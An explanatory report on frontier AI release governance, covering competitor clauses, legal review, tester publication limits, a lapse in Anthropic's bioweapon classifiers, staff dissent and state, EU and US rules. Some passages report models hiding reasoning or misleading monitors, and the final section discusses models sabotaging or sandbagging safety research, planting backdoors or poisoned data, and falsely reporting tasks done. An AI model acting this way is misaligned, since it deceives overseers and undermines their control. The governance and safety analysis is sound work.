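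The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one model prevent little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose a rival releases a model that will explain how to attack a power grid. Strict filters on an OpenAI model would then annoy legitimate security researchers, while attackers would use the rival's model.

This works less well if the second model is better, cheaper or easier to use, because it would then help attackers who couldn't manage with the first. The comparison is also hard to make quickly. OpenAI knows its own safeguards well but can only probe a competitor's from outside, and its staff would be under commercial pressure to finish. If two companies had such a clause, each could cite the other's weaker safeguards, although the duty to stay more protective than the competitor should slow this down.

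Anthropic's policy also depends partly on what competitors do. In February 2026, the company dropped its promise to reduce the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever others did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

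Anthropic's main advantage here is that its board and the Trust must approve any argument based on competitors. OpenAI's conditions are more specific about safeguards, but its Safety Advisory Group can only advise on whether they are met. OpenAI may change the clause, since it was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026.

### What the lawyers check

Lawyers mainly check whether a release would break a law or contract, or expose the company to lawsuits. Companies publish little about this work, and Anthropic's policy gives its lawyers no formal vote on a release. Even so, a lawyer who tells executives that a release would be illegal can probably delay it, because few executives would knowingly break the law.

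Some of these checks can start long before the model exists.

| Subject | A typical question | When lawyers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Can the company lawfully copy and train on this material? | Before training |
| Privacy | Did the people behind this data agree to its use? | Mostly before training |
| Contracts | Would the launch break a promise to a partner or supplier? | Mostly before the final tests |
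| Liability | Could the company have foreseen and prevented a harm? | Once testers report their findings |
| Regulatory duties | Are the required documents complete and correct? | Mostly after the final tests |
| Public safety claims | Does the evidence support every sentence? | After the final tests |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that its web crawler follows website operators' instructions for crawlers and does not access password-protected pages, and that it used data from Claude users only if they had opted in. Lawyers could have checked most of this early, because the model's public web data ended months before the launch. A problem they find late could cause a very long delay, since removing the influence of some documents from a finished model may require retraining it.

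Under Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as partnerships for distributing a model, to check that they are consistent with the policy. Without this review, a sales team could promise a customer access by a certain date before anyone had tested the model.

A company needs to check its regulatory duties separately because its safety framework and the law can define the same term differently. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses the definition in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes its safety measures under the European Union's code of practice, but the company still uses its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions. A model can therefore satisfy the company's framework before lawyers have established that it satisfies the law.

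Public claims about safety need the most careful reading, because a single word can change a promise. In the first version of the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic said it had committed to writing a sabotage report for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. Five days after the launch, it changed this to "all future frontier models", to match its original promise. On the same day, in its record of policy changes, it described the commitment as covering models "clearly exceeding" Opus 4.5. A model slightly more capable than Opus 4.5 would need a report under the first wording, but perhaps not under the "clearly exceeding" wording.

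Anthropic's legal risk grew when its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, because investors can sue a public company over misleading statements. Mowshowitz thought the share filing played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Lawyers now have to keep what Anthropic tells investors consistent with what its safety staff write in system cards and Risk Reports.

If a tester warns in writing that a model is dangerous and the company releases it anyway, a court may later see the warning. This liability risk gives executives a good reason to take the warning seriously, but lawyers may also prefer that staff write fewer or vaguer warnings. That would protect the company in court but leave it with worse evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

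Lawyers also affect what the public learns. Anthropic may remove material from a Risk Report to comply with export controls, national security restrictions or contracts, or to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, but it must disclose that it made each removal. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked it whether the draft left out anything important. The model's objection, according to The Next Web, was that the company had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed version.

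That review took 24 minutes. Similar software could also compare each claim in a system card with the test results, which would speed up the slowest part of the final legal check. People would still need time to decide what to do about the objections and act on them. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and wrote that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail, given more time, but it published the report anyway.

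### Who decides what testers can publish

An outside tester who thinks a release is unsafe could try to hold it back by telling the public, but OpenAI's contracts make this very difficult before launch. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testers. Under one of them, testers may use their work for research and publication only if the use is noncommercial, reveals no confidential information without written permission, and has OpenAI's prior written approval.

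The definition of confidential information is broad enough to include the output of any model that OpenAI has not publicly released by the proposed publication date, and everything the tester created or discovered by using such a model. In another excerpt, even the terms of the agreement are confidential.

This definition also covers "versions and snapshots" of models. If a tester finds a dangerous behaviour in an early checkpoint and OpenAI releases a later version, the checkpoint may never become public. The finding could then remain confidential after the launch, although readers would want to know whether the released version still had the behaviour. Since outside testers often get early checkpoints, this could affect a lot of their work.

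The terms vary. Under one excerpt, researchers can publish noncommercial work based on the publicly available version of a model without OpenAI's approval, and most confidentiality duties end after two years. A company that releases a new model every seven weeks or so would release about 15 in that time.

OpenAI says it reviews testers' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Both reasons are legitimate, since a report could reveal a working method for misuse or describe a test incorrectly. OpenAI has also approved publications by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, and it offers to pay all its testers regardless of the results. But an approval right broad enough to prevent factual mistakes can also keep embarrassing findings from being published, and outsiders cannot tell how many reports went unpublished.

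Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports are better in this respect. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about how Anthropic behaved during the review. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule for pre-release testers. It would have a week to object to specific passages on security or accuracy grounds, and the tester could then publish the rest.

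### Where the checks worked and where they failed

OpenAI's framework affected the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

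Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating meant that OpenAI had to build stronger safeguards before the launch, but it did not hold the model back for long. Astra launched two days after the confirmation.

Anthropic has also held models back, including Mythos Preview and later a system it calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. But Anthropic has no plans to sell Model 2 and hasn't put it through the full set of pre-release tests, so holding it back is weak evidence that the company would stop a product it wanted to launch.

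The clearest failure was in safeguards that Anthropic thought were working. In May 2025, it began using classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging that would have sent suspicious conversations to reviewers. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the classifiers were meant to stop.

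After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses.

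Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most conversations were short. This is plausible, though any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag would probably have gone unnoticed. Anthropic also admitted that finding this failure made it more likely that there are others like it that remain unknown.

The gap lasted through the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, although the two executives had approved Opus 4.6 on the condition that it had these protections. Anthropic also missed the gap in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, because it hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Testing each model for longer would probably not have helped, because the testers were examining the models and the fault was in one of the routes used to access them. Someone needed to list every route, send a harmless test request through each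 one and check that the classifier blocked it. Software could repeat that check every day.

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company about another incident on the same platforms, in which contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The company found that nobody had taken the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or reached customer data.

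Anthropic deserves credit for making all this public. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he was once sceptical of such reports but came to value them because this one included alarming information the company did not have to disclose. The Next Web reported that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. Other companies may have fewer failures, or they may be looking less carefully or publishing less.

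### Staff who doubt that a model is safe

Employees who disagree with a release have some ways to object. At Anthropic, they can anonymously report a possible breach of the safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. The board gets a summary every quarter. Anthropic also shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

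These channels are mainly useful when someone has broken the rules. If an employee believes the executives followed every rule and still made a terrible decision, there is no breach to report. A quarterly summary could reach the board too late, after the company has released two more models.

Disagreement of this more basic kind seems to be common. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

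Some employees think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

The report doesn't show how many employees hold these views. Worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist, and two dozen sources are a small fraction of the two companies' staff. Still, the sources' claims about hidden reasoning fit the evidence that models increasingly recognise tests and adapt to them. The companies hadn't released the models in question, so their internal checks may have been working.

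OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. It cited its delay of a recent training run. Anthropic is right about internal models. If a company holds back a product but lets thousands of staff and automated agents use the same model, the release decision controls only part of the risk.

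### Whether a company can judge its own models

Most of the people who assess a model before launch work for the company that wants to sell it. Critics can reasonably argue that they aren't independent, however honest they are. Their pay, promotion and often the value of their shares depend on the company, and they have to keep working with colleagues whose launch they might delay.

Anthropic accepts much of this argument when it chooses outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. No employee could meet these conditions, including the chief executive, who approves the reports.

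People usually reply that only insiders have the access and speed to do the job, and this is true of some tests. The outside experts who reviewed the misuse experiment on gpt-oss did not repeat it, because OpenAI thought few organisations outside the major AI companies had the equipment and skills to do so. Insiders can also read private messages, search millions of conversations and change a safeguard the same day.

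Anthropic's two failures on the contractor platforms support both sides. Its employees had all the access they needed but didn't notice for eleven months that the classifiers were inactive. An outsider exposed the stolen key, but only insiders could have shut it off in 90 minutes. Testing and repairs require access, but access doesn't guarantee that anyone will look where the problem is.

Approving a release takes much less access than testing one. An outsider can read the report, the criticism and the main results, and then question the people who produced them, without running many experiments. Three or four days might be enough if the outsider already knew the company's earlier models. Companies could therefore leave most of the testing to insiders and still require independent approval for the models that come closest to a dangerous threshold.

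The approver would have to understand the evidence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so it would probably need its own technical staff. It would also need the right to refuse approval when documents arrive too late to review. Otherwise, a company could send several hundred pages the evening before a launch and treat the lack of an objection as consent.

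## What laws and governments require before a release

Neither the European Union nor any US state requires a company to get permission before it releases a frontier model. Their laws mostly require the company to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each model by the day it launches. Regulators can then penalise a company that broke the rules. The closest a government has come so far to vetoing a release was in June 2026, when the US federal government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

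### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its requirements apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires a company it covers to have two documents to release a model. The first is a safety framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before a release. The second is a transparency report, due by launch day, that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside testers. A system card can serve as this report.

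The law doesn't set a minimum testing time or require any particular test. A company has to describe its approach to outside testing, but it could comply while doing very little. The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model that made thousands of users emotionally dependent on it would not meet this definition.

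If a critical safety incident occurs after launch, the company has 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Most reportable incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Anthropic's eleven months without working bioweapon classifiers on its contractor platforms would probably not have counted, because there is no known case of harm.

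Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. The company only has to post the transparency report on its website, so no official has to read it before the launch.

Under SB 53, staff who assess or manage safety risks can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the company may not punish them for it. This applies even if the company has followed all its own rules. The attorney general could therefore learn of a dangerous release before launch, but the law provides no power to stop it.

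### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's law almost word for word, including the provisions on the framework and the launch-day report.

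New York is stricter about incidents. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. Large developers also need a current registration to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. To register, a company must provide its owners, addresses and contacts, but not its test results. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day. The penalty for breaking the main rules is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

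A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system. It can write further rules on what companies must report, so the state could respond to a new problem without passing another law.

New York's RAISE Act nearly required yearly outside audits too. The requirement was in the version described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025), but it is not in the final text.

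Illinois is now the only one of the three states to require them, according to the same law firm's later briefing, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 7 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Registration comes first, and the duties to publish and follow a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. The law sets no later date for the launch-day report, so that duty appears to start in 2027. Incident deadlines and maximum fines are about the same as in New York.

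The rules for auditors in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are fairly strong. The auditor must have access to people who understand the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company can't make payment depend on the result. It must show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

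However, the audit is annual and does not delay any release. Suppose a company skips a promised test for a model it launches in February 2028, and the auditor reports this in December. The public might read about it in January 2029, by which time a company releasing models at Anthropic's recent pace would have launched about ten more. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still get a very good audit.

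Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. All three laws also require regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most advanced models. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do this. Most of the relevant companies have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

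The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires more work before a launch than the state laws do. A company must identify the risks, test the model, and use the criteria in its framework to decide whether each risk is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It must also have approved the framework at least two weeks before the launch.

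Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the company has already assessed or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. Both inside and outside testers must have enough time, and the code gives at least 20 working days as an example. METR had half that with Mythos 5.1. This doesn't prove a breach, because the figure is only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

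The company then writes a Model Report for the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and how it made the decision. It includes at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did. It also describes the resources testers received. The code counts time as a resource, so the AI Office should be able to learn how long testers had, even when the system card leaves this out. The public normally gets only a summary of the report.

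The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company can have up to 15 more working days if it sends an interim report with its main justification straight away and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The code does not require the company to wait for officials to read either version before releasing the model.

After that, the company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen.

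The code also gives outside researchers better publication terms than OpenAI's contracts with its pre-release testers. Companies must give some independent evaluators free access to released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. Companies can normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by no more than 30 working days. These terms prevent a company from suppressing a finding about a product that people are using, but they don't help someone who wants to publish a warning before the launch.

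Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these obligations. It can demand documents, access a model to test it, order safeguards, and seek to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

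The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss problems with the company, and will consider formal powers such as fines if these fail. This approach seems sensible for a complicated dispute about test methods, but less suitable for a dangerous model that is about to launch.

### Legal deadlines and release intervals

The table compares the main deadlines with the pace of releases. It uses Anthropic's recent average of one model every 34 days and OpenAI's average of one every 52 days.

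| Rule | Time | Anthropic models in that time | OpenAI models in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch report in California, New York and Illinois | Due by launch day | 0 | 0 |
| Incident report in New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Incident report in California | 15 days | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Incident report in the EU | 2 to 15 days | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.3 |
| EU Model Report with the longest delay | 15 working days after launch | 0.6 | 0.4 |
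| EU example of enough time for most tests | At least 20 working days | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| US government's early access | Up to 30 days before launch | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Publishing a changed framework in the three states | 30 days after the change | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| EU update on a company's most capable models | Every 6 months | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Illinois audit | Every year | 10.7 | 7.0 |

The launch-day rules can keep up with any pace of release because each release sets its own deadline. But they guarantee only that the documents exist, and a company can comply with a report that gives little detail and covers a week of testing.

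The EU's extra 15 working days can take up much of the time between model releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If it had taken the full delay, the final Model Report would have been due on 24 September, five days before GPT-6.1 Sol came out. Until the final report arrived, officials would have had the interim report but not the full test results.

The six-month update will rarely matter while companies release models this fast. It applies only to a company's most capable models, and few stay in that group for six months. Anthropic, for example, released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 within six months of Opus 4.5.

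### When a company's promises become enforceable

Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" now breaks state law and can be fined. The same will apply in New York from 2027 and in Illinois from 2028.

A law that requires AI companies to follow their own safety frameworks gives company lawyers a new reason to slow a launch. Suppose a framework promises a six-week uplift trial before every major release, and the executives want to launch after five weeks. A lawyer can now tell them that launching early would be illegal, whereas previously the safety team could only object that it was a bad idea.

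But the lawyer can also suggest a different promise for next time, such as "appropriate testing, which may include uplift trials". The company could then launch after five weeks, or after one, without clearly breaking its word. The laws list the subjects a framework must cover but don't specify how strict it must be. New York's wording might help a little, since it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

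Many companies' safety frameworks were already vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

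The study measured companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and some may do more than they promise. It also can't show that SB 53 caused the vagueness, because the law had not yet taken effect. But it suggests that stricter commitments are practical, because a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

California also lets a company change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore seems to allow a company to relax a rule, launch a model under the new version, and explain the change almost a month later. Even prompt publication can leave outsiders little time to object, as when Anthropic revised its biological weapons threshold two weeks before launching Fable 5.

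The state fines are small relative to revenue. A company with just over $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is about 18 hours' revenue, and much less for OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU's 3% is about eleven days' revenue for any company large enough for the percentage to apply, which is a much stronger reason to delay a launch. A finding that a company broke the law could also help customers or investors who sue it. But a company that cared only about money might often prefer the state fine to a two-week delay.

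### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

One alleged breach of SB 53 depended on the meaning of an unclear promise. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

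Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had failed to follow the framework because it didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the launch.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". In OpenAI's view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which means the ability to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI said it had clarified this in the safety report it released with the model.

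OpenAI may well be right about what it originally meant, but its clarification came with the model, too late for anyone who wanted to know beforehand what the company had promised. OpenAI's reading also doesn't obviously settle the matter, because the system card says GPT-5.3-Codex can take on "long-running tasks". Someone would have to check whether that ability amounts to what the framework means by long-range autonomy, and it may fall short.

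Only the attorney general, not the Midas Project, can take the case to court. OpenAI's good faith might not protect it in a lawsuit, because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. The court would have to decide what the framework required, and Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

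The case also gives companies a reason to delay precautions. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by treating the model as High when it could have waited for better evidence. If precaution brings legal trouble, lawyers may advise the next company to wait. Regulators could reduce this problem by being more lenient with a company that applies a stricter category early and makes an honest mistake about its requirements.

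### What the US government can do

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Formally, a company could refuse to take part, or could release a model against officials' advice.

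In practice, the government has stronger tools, including export controls. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department used them to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic restored both on 1 July. OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is hard to refuse when the government can take a model off the market.

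Lawfare's article therefore calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. That seems a fair description of the administration's power, but an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria and usually a way to appeal. A company can't easily prepare for a test without knowing what would count as failing. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

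Thirty days is enough time for useful testing. It contains 20 to 22 working days, about as many as are enough for most tests under the EU code. Officials could repeat the company's automated audits, run long hacking tasks, bring in expert red teamers and adapt their tests to the new model. The government's testers at CAISI got useful results from one week with Opus 4.6. Officials may also know classified details about weapons that a company's testers don't.

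Officials could not finish a six-week uplift trial in 30 days unless they started on an earlier checkpoint. "Up to 30 days" could also mean three days, and the company might still be changing the model or its safeguards during that time. If officials found a serious problem on day 28, they would have to explain it and the company would have to fix it within two days, unless the company agreed to postpone the launch.

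Staffing would be difficult too. If Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing models at their recent pace and officials tested each one for 30 days, an average of about one and a half models would be in testing at any time (30/34 + 30/52 ≈ 1.5). Two full teams could manage this, but testing models from Google, Meta and others would require more teams. Officials could skip minor releases, but they would need quick tests to identify which releases were minor.

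The federal government can stop a release in at least some cases, while state regulators can only punish a company for breaking the rules. The EU can seek a withdrawal, but it wants to talk first. None of these systems requires an official to read the evidence and approve it before every launch.

### Whether the law can follow constant changes

Critics of fixed legal rules can point to frequent small updates, such as the four that OpenAI made to "chat-latest" between early May and early August 2026. If the law had required a 20-day review of each update, OpenAI would have been under review for most of that period. The rapid progress of Claude models on Cybench also suggests that a particular hacking test written into law in 2025 might have been useless a year later.

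The science isn't settled enough for very detailed rules. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the technology is changing too quickly for a stable scientific consensus, and that most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for systems with a narrow purpose. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader predecessor to SB 53 in 2024, he wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The California State Assembly quoted the passage in its analysis of SB 53.

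SB 53 lets each company explain in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. This is flexible, but the company that wants to release an update also decides whether the update needs a report. The state's own process is much slower. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's main definitions once a year, and the legislature would then have to pass them. If a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations turned out to be dangerous, the law could take more than a year to cover it.

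A better approach is to tie the duty to assess risk to what has changed. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code's risk process applies before major deployment decisions, including significant updates. A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its earlier safety case must finish a new assessment and update its report before releasing the change. Small updates don't need this. Between full assessments, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of extra training.

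The code also guards reasonably well against small updates that add up to a large change. Suppose five updates each raise a model's score on a hacking test by two points. If the company compared each version only with the one before, it could dismiss every increase as minor and end up ten points higher without a full assessment. The code instead requires the company to compare each version with a "safe reference model", which must have been through the full process unless it was on the market before the code was published. By the fifth update, the company should therefore see the whole ten-point increase.

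This still depends on tests that can detect the change, which saturated tests can't do. The code requires companies to look for other signs that the risk has grown, but the companies judge those signs themselves, at least at first.

Continuous reporting would help to check those judgements. A company could send the AI Office its automated test results whenever it changed a model, and officials could ask questions when a score changed sharply. Software already generates most of the results, so the reports would take little extra time to produce, but reading them is harder. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. At their 2026 pace, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would release roughly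 60 more models before then.

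## When a new model helps build the next before its tests are finished

Most of the legal duties apply to a public launch. By then, the company's own staff have usually been using the model for weeks, partly to build the next one. A flaw that testers haven't found yet can therefore affect the next model, even if the company postpones the launch.

### How one model goes into the next

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In the full form of this process, a model would design and train its successor without people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company hasn't reached that point. Its staff still choose the goals, but Claude models write most of the code, run experiments and have started to propose some experiments of their own.

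| What the current model does | How a flaw could affect the next model |
|---|---|
| Writes training software | A bug or hidden backdoor stays in code that later training runs use |
| Designs and runs experiments | A wrong result leads researchers to choose a worse training method |
| Writes training examples | The next model learns to imitate a bad habit |
| Grades answers during training | Wrong grades reward bad behaviour |
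| Runs or repairs evaluations | Testers miss a flaw that came from somewhere else |

A model can pass a flaw to its successor without anyone intending it. The most direct routes are the training examples it writes and the grades it gives, because these shape the successor's behaviour. Suppose a model tends to report that a coding task is finished when one part still fails. If it writes examples for its successor, some will contain such false reports. If it also grades the successor's work, it may accept false reports there too, and training will then make them more common.

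Flaws in code are less likely to spread this way because most bugs just crash a program or waste computing time. A model that debugs its own tests can hide a flaw, although this debugging can't create one in its successor.

Anthropic already uses models to write training data, as it did for Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1. According to Mowshowitz, a Mythos model also checks training tasks for anything that would reward seeking power. This is a good use of a model, but if the model has a blind spot, the tasks it overlooks will stay in training.

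A misaligned model could also deliberately pass a flaw on to its successor. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* goes through the eight routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Two involve future models directly, through backdoors in code and poisoned training data. Another two involve safety research, which a model could sabotage or do with less than full effort. Anthropic's analysis leaves out honest mistakes such as sloppy code, which makes sense in a study of sabotage. But such mistakes are probably much more common, and a successor can inherit them too.

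### How much of the work models already do

Anthropic has published more measurements of this than most companies. The table combines figures from *When AI builds itself* with results from the Risk Report that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 1 | 8, second quarter of 2026 |
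| Speedup of a small training program | About 3 times, Opus 4 | About 52 times, Mythos Preview |
| Chose a better next step than a researcher had | 51%, Opus 4.5 | 64%, Mythos Preview |
| Diagnosed hard problems from Anthropic's past work | 54.8%, Mythos Preview | 62.8%, Model 2 |

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because a longer program isn't necessarily a better one. In the speedup test, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, so the models are clearly superhuman at this kind of task. But it is only one part of research, and people set the test's goal and rules in advance.

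The comparison with researchers covers 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic picked these moments because the human choice could be improved on, so 64% doesn't mean the model has better judgement than researchers in general. The diagnosis test is also harder than it looks, because Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. The company thinks a model that could replace its whole research staff would score about 85%.

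In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April, so researchers were using the model in their work before the public knew it existed.

A company that produces four times as much will build models less than four times as fast. Suppose a new model takes 100 days, with 50 days of staff work and 50 days of waiting for computers to finish experiments and training runs. If the staff work goes four times as fast, the total falls to 62.5 days, so the company builds models only 1.6 times as fast. This is roughly consistent with Anthropic's view of its progress, which Mowshowitz summarises as "not quite 2x yet".

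### Internal use before outside tests

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. That is longer than the average gap of 34 days between Anthropic's model releases.

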